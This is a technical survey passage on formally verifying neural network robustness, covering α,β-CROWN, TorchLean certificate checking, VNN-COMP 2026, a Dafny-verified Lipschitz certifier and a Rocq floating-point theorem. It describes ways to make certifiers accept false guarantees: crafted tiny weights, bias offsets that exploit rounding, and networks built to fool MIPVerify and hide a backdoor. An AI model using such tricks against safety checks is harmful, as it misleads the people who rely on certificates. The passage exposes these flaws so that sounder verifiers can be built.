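Intervals can't prove this. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ range over [−1, 2], so both ReLUs range over [0, 2], and the best lower bound intervals give is $m \ge 0 + \tfrac32 - 2 = -\tfrac12$. $m$ would reach that value only if the first ReLU were 0 and the second were 2. No input produces both values, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ share the term $x_1$, but the intervals don't record that dependence.

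### One neuron between two lines

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the connection to the inputs by bounding each neuron with linear functions. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU needs an approximation. For $z$ in [−1, 2] and any α in [0, 1],

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \tfrac23(z+1).$$

The proof has two cases:

- If $z \le 0$, then ReLU(z) = 0. The upper line is at least 0 because $z \ge -1$, and $\alpha z$ is at most 0.
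- If $z \ge 0$, then ReLU(z) = z. The upper line exceeds $z$ by $\tfrac23(z+1) - z = \tfrac13(2 - z)$, which is at least 0 because $z \le 2$. And $\alpha z \le z$ because $\alpha \le 1$.

For any interval $[l, u]$ that crosses zero, the upper line runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$ and has slope $u/(u-l)$. If the interval doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is exactly 0 or $z$ throughout, so no approximation is needed.

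The upper line is the tightest straight-line upper bound on the ReLU over the interval, since it touches the function at both ends. The lower line depends on the choice of α. A small α gives a tighter bound where $z$ is negative, and a large α gives a tighter one where $z$ is positive. The best choice depends on the rest of the network.

### From two neurons to a class margin

The calculation runs backwards from the output. In $m = \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2) + \tfrac32$, the first ReLU has a positive coefficient, so a lower bound on $m$ uses its lower line. The second has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line:

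$$m \;\ge\; \alpha z_1 - \tfrac23(z_2 + 1) + \tfrac32 \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac23\right)x_1 + \left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2} + \tfrac13\right)x_2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} + \tfrac12.$$

The right-hand side is a linear function on a box, so its minimum is at a corner:

$$m \;\ge\; \tfrac16 - \left|\alpha - \tfrac23\right|.$$

With α = 0 this gives −1/2, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1 it gives −1/6. With α = 2/3 the $x_1$ terms cancel and the bound is +1/6, which proves the claim. Any α strictly between 1/2 and 5/6 also proves it, so an approximate value from an optimiser, such as 0.67, is enough.

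α-CROWN finds these slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same backward pass for any network of supported operations. The pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. It first requires an interval for every ReLU, and running the same procedure on that neuron as if it were the output gives the tightest one. A theorem guarantees that the result is a true lower bound if the arithmetic is exact.

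When the bound is still too weak, α,β-CROWN splits the input box and recomputes the bound on each part. If it had kept α = 0 in the example, one of its rules would split the input whose coefficient times width is largest, which here is $x_1$. On the half with $x_1 \ge 0$, both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie in [0, 2], so both ReLUs are exact and $m = x_2 + \tfrac32 \ge \tfrac12$. On the other half, both lie in [−1, 1], and intervals alone give $m \ge 0 + \tfrac32 - 1 = \tfrac12$, so one split is enough to recover the true minimum. The tool handles tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. It can also split on ReLU phases, as Marabou does, and the β in its name stands for the extra parameters that include those splits in the bounds.

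### Networks as graphs in Lean

TorchLean (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a Lean library for writing, running and checking neural networks. Verifiers usually analyse an exported copy of a network. Export can change a padding convention or the meaning of an operation, in which case a correct certificate covers the wrong function. To avoid this, TorchLean uses the same object for running a network and for reasoning about it.

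That object is a graph in which each node has a number, an operation (such as matrix multiplication or ReLU), a list of parent nodes and an output shape. Parents must have smaller numbers than their children, which rules out cycles and allows proofs by induction on the node number. Shapes are part of the types, so if a network's layers have incompatible shapes, Lean rejects it before it runs.

The graph represents the function computed by evaluating its nodes in order. The number type is a parameter, so the same graph can work on real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. Users write models in a style close to PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, and TorchLean translates them into graphs. George and colleagues proved that the translation preserves the outputs for a restricted set of programs without feedback or data-dependent branching. They leave arbitrary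 programs to future work.

### What the checker tests

An outside solver such as α,β-CROWN does the searching and writes a file with four kinds of data for the nodes:

- an interval;
- a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs;
- the slope α of each ReLU whose interval crosses zero;
- optionally, a phase mark β for each ReLU: −1 for inactive, 1 for active and 0 for undecided.

For the small classifier, the file would contain the interval [−1, 2] for both neurons, a slope of about 2/3, and the lower function $\tfrac23 x_2 + \tfrac56$ for the margin.

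The Lean checker goes through the nodes in order. For each one, it first confirms that the node exists in the graph, that the shapes match and that it has already processed the node's parents. It then recomputes the node's bounds from its parents' bounds, using the slopes and marks in the file, and compares the result with the file's bounds. After the last node, it tests whether the output bounds imply the property. If the solver split the input box, the checker repeats this process for each piece and tests that the pieces cover the whole box.

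For a classifier, the last test is usually whether the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. In the example, separate bounds on $f_1$ and $f_2$ would fail this test, because $f_1$ can be as low as 3/2 and $f_2$ as high as 2. The proof works only if it bounds the margin $f_1 - f_2$ directly, and TorchLean has a mode for this.

The checker doesn't repeat the gradient ascent that chose the slopes or the heuristics that chose the splits, because every α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound and a bad choice only makes the bound looser.

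The checker accepts the phase mark β = 1 only if the interval's lower end is at least 0, and β = −1 only if its upper end is at most 0. In both cases the ReLU is already exact, so the mark doesn't tighten the interval. A solver that splits on a ReLU whose interval still crosses zero can't use β to justify the split and has to supply smaller input boxes instead.

George and colleagues describe the comparison of bounds in two ways. In their sample code, a bound in the file may be looser than the recomputed one but never tighter. Elsewhere, they say the checker rounds both bounds to a fixed grid and requires them to match. A match on the grid is weaker evidence, because the bound in the file can be too tight by up to one grid step. That would be harmless for a margin of 1/6, but not for a margin smaller than the step.

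### Theorems, checks and assumptions

The strongest theorems about bounds are for intervals. Suppose the graph is in order and uses only supported operations, each node's interval follows from its parents' intervals by the interval rules, and the inputs lie in their boxes. Then the value at every node lies in that node's interval. A second theorem applies this result to the program that computes the intervals. Both proofs go node by node.

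For the linear bounds, George and colleagues state soundness for a single ReLU, which is the two-case argument above with general $l$, $u$, α and β. They write the end-to-end claim, that the property holds if the certificate passes, as an "intended theorem shape". So an accepted α,β-CROWN certificate has passed an executable check whose steps are each well justified, but no single theorem covers the whole run. The Imandra checker has such a theorem for its simpler certificates.

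Other parts are assumed to be correct without proof. These include the Python script that converts networks and properties from the standard exchange formats, and the GPU code, which is outside Lean's logic.

Some of TorchLean's theorems concern real arithmetic and others concern 32-bit arithmetic. The proof that TorchLean computes gradients correctly is about real numbers. For 32-bit arithmetic, TorchLean includes a bit-level Lean model of the standard operations. George and colleagues proved that each core operation in this model returns the exact real result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows. They also proved an interval method sound for small ReLU networks under 32-bit arithmetic. A theorem about deployed hardware must still assume that the processor behaves like the model, and list that assumption.

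Lean also has built-in floating-point numbers, which are much faster than the model. The kernel can't reason about them because outside code implements them. George and colleagues ran their main benchmark with the 64-bit form of these numbers. They call the results "Lean-verified", but this means that a program written in Lean computed and accepted the bounds, without the kernel checking the arithmetic.

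### Sizes and times

The benchmark consists of 30 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST classifiers.

| Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Linear bounds, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Linear bounds with imported α, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN outside Lean, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

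Interval bounds proved none of the properties here, which shows how quickly they loosen over several layers. Importing the optimised slopes saved time but proved no further properties. George and colleagues suggest that better results would need more data in the certificate, such as splits or tighter intervals for the inner neurons. The external solver proved more than twice as many properties, but its answers count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker replays the certificates.

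A second, easier experiment uses a classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits that is a single linear layer with no ReLUs. It labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them for changes of up to 0.02 per input. The average check took 0.032 milliseconds, which is little evidence of how fast checks would be on deeper networks.

The third experiment measures how much explicit 32-bit arithmetic slows computation. For a neural controller, one round of searching for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long. A user could leave this step in Python because it is a search, but the slowdown explains why the main benchmark used the built-in numbers.

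*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026), part of an earlier line of work in Isabelle, defines feed-forward networks both as graphs of neurons and as sequences of layers, and proves that the two definitions agree wherever both apply. Its tool imports trained models from TensorFlow.js, a JavaScript library for machine learning, and turns the stored 32-bit weights into real-number constants in the logic. Users then prove properties of the network in Isabelle with the library's proof methods, so they don't need an outside solver or certificate. The worked examples are tiny. They are a compass and a classifier for lines on a grid, and in the file that illustrates the import, the weights and bias total three numbers. TorchLean handles larger networks because it uses other programs to find the bounds, but it relies on more assumptions as a result.

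### The verifiers themselves, in 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP shows how much the uncertified tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about networks with up to 138 million parameters, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, about 94%. Three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question; some of these questions originally took days. The best tool settled only 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, which were chosen to include ones that had timed out before.

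Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 questions settled. Its developers made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Komendantskaya's case for checking answers instead of proving the solver correct seems even stronger when an AI has written the solver.

A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they look for disagreements. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. If the output violates the property exactly, the organisers accept the counterexample and the other tool loses points. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points,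 but no other tool loses any. The organisers' run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a verdict very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

This procedure catches a false "holds" only if some other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks, so the right answers are known from the start. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where the usual gradient search is unlikely to find them. The organisers want to explore using known answers as ground truth in future scoring.

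The published error counts are hard to interpret because they combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples. The tool Agate has 955 errors, while α,β-CROWN has one. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that garbled its counterexamples.

Entrants don't have to give checkable evidence for a "holds" answer. One entrant, SobolBox, samples points, searches for extreme outputs nearby and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but SobolBox still received credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu, with no penalties. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received credit for nine, more than any other tool, and was penalised for two further answers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal.

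## Lipschitz bounds: a robustness certifier verified in Dafny

The certificates from Marabou and α,β-CROWN each cover one region of inputs, so guarantees for 10,000 images take 10,000 separate proofs. A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a network's outputs can change anywhere, so one calculation per network serves every image. The calculation is also short enough that a team can prove the program for it correct. *Artifact accompanying the paper "A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks"* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) contains a program of this kind, written and verified in Dafny.

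### How far an output can move

Distances here are Euclidean: the length $\|v\|$ of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, define the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ as

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

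If the input to a network $f$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the output moves by at most $\text{Lip}(f)\,\varepsilon$, where $\text{Lip}(f)$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, so certifiers use the network's layers to compute an upper bound.

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and then applies the ReLU. The operator norm $\|W\|$ is the smallest number $c$ such that $\|Wv\| \le c\|v\|$ for every vector $v$. Since $Wx - Wx' = W(x - x')$, this is also the Lipschitz constant of multiplication by $W$. Biases cancel in the difference, so they don't affect it. The ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For $n$ layers, the product $\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_n\|$ is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

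Robustness depends on the class margins, which allow a tighter bound. Let $h$ be the output of the last hidden layer and $w_i$ the row of $W_n$ for class $i$. The margin of class $i$ over class $j$ is $m_{ij} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$, apart from any bias. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|a \cdot b| \le \|a\|\,\|b\|$, so the margin has the Lipschitz bound

$$L_{ij} = \|w_i - w_j\| \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \|W_k\|.$$

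Anywhere within ε of $x$, the margin is at least $m_{ij}(x) - \varepsilon L_{ij}$. If class $i$ wins at $x$, it still wins throughout that ball as long as

$$m_{ij}(x) > \varepsilon L_{ij} \quad\text{for every other class } j.$$

### A two-layer example

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\qquad f_1 = 3h_1,\qquad f_2 = 4h_2.$$

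The matrix $W_1$ sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two vectors are perpendicular and span the plane, so $\|W_1\|$ is the larger of the two stretch factors, 3. The rows of the last layer differ by (3, −4), which has length 5, so the margin bound is $L = 5 \times 3 = 15$.

At the input (1, 0), the hidden values are 2 and 1, the scores are 6 and 4, and the margin is 2. For ε = 0.1 the test passes because the margin exceeds $0.1 \times 15 = 1.5$. Bounding the two scores separately would give $9 + 12 = 21$ instead of 15, and the test would fail because $0.1 \times 21 = 2.1$ exceeds the margin.

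The largest radius that passes is 2/15, or about 0.133. The actual distance to the nearest input with a different answer is 0.371, because both ReLUs stay active around this point and the margin there is $2x_1 - 5x_2$. The product of norms bounds the effect of a change as if it were in the worst direction for every layer at once. Here $W_1$ stretches most along (1, 1), but the margin is most sensitive to hidden-layer changes along (3, −4), which is nearly perpendicular.

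On ordinary networks the bound is too loose to be useful, but training can tighten it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds the test to the network as an extra output, written ⊥. Its value is the highest score that any competing class could reach, relative to the winner, after a worst-case change of size ε. If ⊥ is the largest output, the network gives no answer. Training counts ⊥ as a mistake, which lowers the Lipschitz bound. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the bound was about 12 million for a conventionally trained network and 15.8 for one trained this way. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, against 5.8 and 2,516 seconds for two earlier methods.

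Leino and colleagues proved that if a separate local Lipschitz constant around each image certifies some finite set of points, there is a classifier whose single global constant certifies the same points. Training may not find that classifier, however.

### Bounding a matrix norm from above

The Lipschitz bounds depend on the operator norms, and a large matrix's norm can't be seen directly from its entries. Leino and colleagues estimated the norms with power iteration, which starts from a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces $v$ with $M^{\mathsf T}Mv$ (where $M^{\mathsf T}$ is $M$ with rows and columns swapped), and returns $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$.

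For $W_1$, starting from (1, 0), the successive ratios are 2.2361, 2.9837 and 2.9998. They approach the norm, 3, from below and can't exceed it, because the norm is the largest value this ratio takes for any vector. More iterations shrink the error, but they never turn the estimate into an overestimate. A slightly low estimate makes $L$ slightly low, and the test can then pass a point that isn't robust.

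A bad starting vector can also make the method fail. From (1, −1), each step returns the same vector, so the ratio is 1 every time and appears to have converged. With 1 in place of 3, $L$ would be 5, and the test at (1, 0) would accept ε = 0.39, because $0.39 \times 5 = 1.95$ is less than 2. But the input (0.86, 0.36) is 0.386 away and has a margin of −0.08. A random start is almost never such a vector, but a soundness proof has to cover every start.

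Delattre and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random matrices of 2,000 × 1,000 entries. The power iteration estimate stayed below the true norm at every step, and some runs needed up to 5,000 steps to converge fully. They also compared published methods on ResNet18, a common image network. For one layer, a claimed upper bound that relied on power iteration was 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. The reference also came from power iteration, so the true norm could be even higher.

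Their alternative, Gram iteration, updates the matrix instead of a vector:

$$M_0 = M,\qquad M_{k+1} = M_k^{\mathsf T}M_k,\qquad \|M\| \;\le\; \|M_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The bound holds for every $n$, and the argument needs two facts:

- $\|M\| \le \|M\|_F$, by applying Cauchy–Schwarz to each row.
- $\|M\|^2 \le \|M^{\mathsf T}M\|$, because $\|Mv\|^2 = v\cdot(M^{\mathsf T}Mv) \le \|v\|\,\|M^{\mathsf T}Mv\|$.

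So a bound on the last matrix becomes a bound on the first after $n$ square roots. For the example, one exact step gives

$$W_1^{\mathsf T}W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},\qquad \|W_1\| \le \sqrt{\sqrt{5^2+4^2+4^2+5^2}} = 82^{1/4} \approx 3.0092.$$

The bound is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.1623$ with no steps and $6562^{1/8} \approx 3.00006$ with two. The numbers under the roots after zero, one and two steps are $10 = 3^2 + 1^2$, $82 = 3^4 + 1^4$ and $6562 = 3^8 + 1^8$, where 3 and 1 are the factors by which $W_1$ stretches its two directions. Each step squares these factors, so the largest soon dominates the sum. On the random matrices, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps.

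The steps are necessary in practice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that simple closed-form bounds such as the plain Frobenius norm overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplying these overestimates across all the layers inflates $L$ by a factor of $10^4$ to $10^{10}$, so no image would pass certification.

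### Fractions, truncation and square roots

Multiplying a matrix by itself roughly doubles the number of digits in each entry, so a dozen exact steps would produce entries thousands of times as long as the original weights. The Dafny certifier therefore divides each new matrix by a bound $r$ on its Frobenius norm and cuts the result off after 16 decimal places. Let $T$ be the truncated matrix and $E$ the part cut off. Then $M^{\mathsf T}M = r(T + E)$ and

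$$\|M\| \le \sqrt{r\,(\|T\| + \|E\|)}.$$

For example, dividing the matrix with entries 5 and 4 by $r = 9.1$ and truncating to two decimal places gives entries 0.54 and 0.43. The Frobenius norm of $T$ is at most 0.9763 and that of $E$ at most 0.0191, so $\|W_1\| \le \sqrt{9.1 \times 0.9954}$, which is less than 3.0097. This bound is slightly looser than 3.0092 but still valid. A program that ignored $E$ would get 2.981, which is below the true norm of 3.

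Square roots are the other difficulty, because $\sqrt2$ isn't a fraction. The certifier uses Heron's method, which repeats

$$r \leftarrow \tfrac12\left(r + \frac{x}{r}\right).$$

Each step replaces the current estimate $r$ of $\sqrt{x}$ with $(r + x/r)/2$. The new value exceeds $\sqrt{x}$ by exactly $(r - \sqrt{x})^2/(2r)$, which is never negative, so every iterate is an upper bound however early the loop stops. For $x = 2$ the sequence is 2, 3/2, 17/12, 577/408. The last value is about 0.000002 above $\sqrt{2}$, and we can check that it is too large because $577^2 = 2\cdot408^2 + 1$. The certifier stops once a step changes the value by no more than $10^{-11}$.

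Dafny's type `real` means the mathematical reals in specifications but becomes a fraction in the compiled program. For Dafny's Rust library, docs.rs' *Type Alias BigRational* defines this fraction as a ratio of two integers of any size. The compiled arithmetic matches the specification here because the program only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares, and those operations are exact on fractions.

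### What Dafny proves

The certifier has two stages. The first runs once per network, bounding the operator norms by Gram iteration and filling a table with the margin bounds $L_{ij}$. The second runs for each image and takes only the network's output vector, ε and the table. It returns false if any class has $\varepsilon L_{ij} \ge m_{ij}$, and true otherwise. The second stage takes about 8 milliseconds per image, including reading and printing text, regardless of the size of the network.

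The postcondition of the second stage covers every network $N$ and input $v$ that could have produced the given output vector. If the table holds valid margin bounds for $N$ and the method returns true, then

$$\|u - v\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ArgMax}(N(u)) = \text{ArgMax}(N(v)) \quad\text{for every input } u,$$

where ArgMax picks the class with the highest score. The postcondition of the first stage is that the table does hold valid margin bounds. The specification spells out $N(v)$ as matrix products and ReLUs. It defines the operator norm in a "ghost" function, which exists only for proofs and which no program can run: the norm is a nonnegative number that limits the stretch of every vector, and no smaller number does.

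Dafny's verifier runs on Boogie, an intermediate language for program verifiers, and the SMT solver Z3 (*Draft Dafny Reference Manual*, 2022). For a loop, the programmer writes an invariant, a statement that should be true before and after every pass. Dafny then generates formulas asserting that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition at the end. The invariant of the square-root loop is $r \ge \sqrt{x}$. The loop that builds a margin bound works backwards from the last layer, multiplying by one norm at a time, and its invariant is that $r$ is a valid margin bound for the layers processed so far.

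Z3 handles the formulas automatically once it has the relevant mathematics, but it doesn't discover facts about all vectors and all matrices by itself. Tobler and colleagues supplied these as lemmas, which in Dafny are methods that the compiler ignores and the verifier checks. The margin loop needed three:

1. An upper bound on the length of a vector is also an upper bound on the operator norm of the one-row matrix that contains it.
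2. For a single layer, an upper bound on the norm of row $i$ minus row $j$ is a valid margin bound.
3. If $r$ is a valid margin bound for the later layers and $s$ is at least the norm of the layer before them, then $s\,r$ is a valid margin bound for all of them together.

The first two establish the invariant before the loop starts, and the third preserves it.

The certifier assumes Cauchy–Schwarz and the two facts behind Gram iteration as axioms, without proving them in Dafny. All three are textbook results, so the main risk is that one was stated incorrectly, which Dafny would not detect. By comparison, Desmartin and colleagues proved the direction of the Farkas lemma that their Imandra checker uses. The certifier's trusted base also includes Z3, Boogie and the Dafny compiler.

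The Dafny certifier follows Komendantskaya's advice to verify a small checker, but in a different way. The hard search happens during training, where errors cannot make a certificate false, and the remaining calculation is small enough to verify in full.

### Three faults in the unverified program

Leino and colleagues had proved on paper that their test was sound, but Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the code that implemented it certify points that are not robust.

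Verified robust accuracy is the share of test points that a network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies. In the worst case, the program reported 98.42% at ε = 1.58, although adversarial examples existed for 8,682 of the points it had certified. A value this high should look suspicious, because the best figure Leino and colleagues published for MNIST at this radius was 62.8%.

The cause was a guard against division by zero. After each step of power iteration, the program should divide the vector by its length, but it divided by the length plus $10^{-9}$. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but not for a layer whose only weight is $10^{-5}$. One step multiplies a vector of length 1 by $10^{-10}$, and the faulty division then returns a vector of length 1/11 instead of 1. Further steps shrink the vector again, which lowers the estimate of the norm. For a small test network with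 this first layer, the program gave a margin bound of $1.887 \times 10^{-5}$, below the true constant of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

A network with very small weights can still be accurate. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer by $10^{-5}$ scales every score by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. An attacker could therefore supply an accurate network for which the program gives worthless guarantees.

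The second fault was in how the program handled ties. To compute ⊥, the program must leave out the winning class and take the maximum over the others, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winning score. When two classes tied for first place, it therefore ignored the winner's closest competitor. In a two-class network that outputs (0, 0) for the input 0, no competitor remained, so ⊥ became minus infinity and the program certified the point for every ε. That input lies on the boundary between the classes, so it isn't robust for any positive ε.

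The third was floating-point underflow. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights, plus and minus the smallest normal 32-bit number, about $1.18 \times 10^{-38}$. The program computed a margin bound of exactly 0, so it certified all outputs against changes of any size. The true constant is about $2.35 \times 10^{-38}$. The Dafny certifier returns $7.28 \times 10^{-12}$ for the same network, which is far too large but safe. The excess comes from Heron's method, which starts at 1, halves its value at each step because $x$ is almost zero, and stops after 37 steps.

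None of these faults shows up on a normally trained network, as the results below confirm. They matter when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat, or when a network has very small weights that go unnoticed.

### Results on three image collections

The team trained three networks with the method of Leino and colleagues, discarded the ⊥ output and ran the certifier on all 10,000 test images in each dataset. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Murray gives the layer sizes.

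| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer | 8 layers of 128 | 256, then 11 layers of 128 | 512, 256, then 6 layers of 128 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Radius ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Certified, Dafny program | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Certified, unverified program | 95.76% | 83.70% | 46.42% |
| Certified and correct, Dafny program | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
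| Gram iterations | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 min | about 20 min | 19 h |

A certificate at Euclidean radius 0.3 covers the box of images from the start of the report, with ε = 0.01 at each pixel. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is $0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.28$, so the box fits inside the ball of radius 0.3.

Verifying the certifier lowers the share of images it certifies by at most 0.3 percentage points. On MNIST, the bounds are close to the best possible. The certifier proves 95.74% of the test images robust, and several standard attacks failed to change the network's answer for about 97.5%, so the true share of robust images lies between those two figures.

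The results for CIFAR-10 are weaker. The certifier certified 46.1% of the test images, and stronger attacks that Murray ran later changed the network's answer for 33.4%. About a fifth of the images remain undecided, which Murray takes as a sign that the global bound is loose here. The network itself is also weak. More advanced designs reach a verified robust accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius, but their certifiers are unverified, and the Dafny program can't process those designs.

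The running time comes from multiplying large matrices of fractions. An MNIST image has 784 inputs and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the first Gram step turns the first layer into a square matrix of that width. Multiplying square matrices takes time proportional to the cube of the width, so CIFAR-10 should take about 60 times as long as MNIST, or 66 times after allowing for the extra iteration. The measured ratio is 67. Much of this work is avoidable because $M$ and $M^{\mathsf T}$ have the same norm, so the program could iterate on $MM^{\mathsf T}$, which is only 512 wide for CIFAR-10's first layer. Murray makes this change in a later certifier, which also runs the iteration in floating-point numbers with tracked errors.

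The wait occurs once per trained network, so it is tolerable for a finished product but awkward for anyone who retrains often. The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Adding biases should be easy, since they don't affect the Lipschitz bounds, but convolutional layers would need new specifications and proofs. The theorem also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Running networks round their results, and Murray has found certified inputs for which this rounding breaks the guarantee.

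## Real and floating-point networks: a robustness theorem in Rocq

Deployed networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the Dafny certifier's theorem doesn't cover. Murray found inputs where this matters, then proved a robustness theorem in Rocq for the network as it runs in floating-point arithmetic.

### False certificates from a correct certifier

Murray's search starts from a test image and finds a nearby point that the network classifies differently. It narrows the line between them to a pair of points on either side of the decision boundary. Then it moves outwards to the furthest point that the certifier still certifies at a radius reaching across the boundary. The search returned 30 counterexamples for each of the three image classifiers from the Dafny evaluation, in each of 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. Murray re-checked every counterexample using exact fractions.

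The first counterexamples have radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, whereas the standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. An attacker gains little from changes that small. A second search therefore started from every certified test image at the standard radius and was limited to images that an ordinary 8-bit file can store. It found no counterexamples for the normally trained networks, though it can miss some.

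The search did find false certificates after Murray changed the biases. The altered network adds a huge number to every activation in the last hidden layer, a million for MNIST, and subtracts its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two cancel, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the addition rounds away any finer detail. The certifier cannot detect this because the Lipschitz bounds don't depend on biases. It certified 9,549 MNIST test images for the altered network, and 24 of those certificates were false. The search refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

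A network with one input shows the effect:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x + 2^{20}),\qquad f_1 = h - 2^{20},\qquad f_2 = 0.05.$$

In exact arithmetic, for $x$ between 0 and 1, $f_1 = x$, so the margin of class 1 is $x - 0.05$ and its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above $2^{20}$ are 0.125 apart, so $f_1$ is $x$ rounded to a multiple of 0.125. Take ε = 0.07 and two different inputs:

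- At $x = 0.125$ nothing rounds. The margin is 0.075, the test passes, and the exact network is indeed robust. But at 0.06 the 32-bit network rounds $f_1$ down to 0 and picks class 2.
- At $x = 0.07$ the 32-bit network rounds $f_1$ up to 0.125, so the margin again appears to be 0.075 and the test passes. The exact margin is only 0.02, and at 0.04 even the exact network picks class 2.

Fixing this requires adding a separate rounding term to the allowance $\varepsilon L$. A larger Lipschitz constant doesn't work, because $\varepsilon L$ shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$ while the rounding error stays the same size. In the example, $f_1$ jumps by 0.125 between two neighbouring 32-bit inputs near 0.0625, which are $2^{-27}$ apart. Covering this jump would take a constant of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, and then no input would pass at a useful radius.

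### Earlier attacks on verifiers

Researchers already knew that rounding could mislead other kinds of verifier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is designed to either prove a property or find a counterexample. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found the worst image in the permitted box and made small random changes to it until the actual network gave a different answer.

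They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Whether a network is safe can therefore depend on the software that runs it, even when the weights are the same.

CROWN, the looser method behind α,β-CROWN, did better. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so it made no false claims about the dimmed images. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false claim by choosing the network's weights and architecture themselves. They also considered verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. This guarantees nothing without a proof of how large the gap must be.

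Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose behaviour differs completely from what MIPVerify reports, and used them to hide a backdoor in an ordinary classifier. They argue that verifiers should check the network as computed, including the order of its additions. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) addresses the other source of error, rounding in the certifier's own calculation, and finds counterexamples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

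Murray's counterexamples show that the bounds of exact Lipschitz certifiers, though loose, are not always loose enough to cover rounding error. The results above left this question open, although CROWN's result made it plausible that the looseness would be enough.

### How far rounding can move an activation

Write fl for the rounded result of an operation. As long as nothing overflows, the standard model of floating-point arithmetic is

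$$\text{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta) + \eta,\qquad |\delta| \le u,\quad |\eta| \le \eta_{\max}.$$

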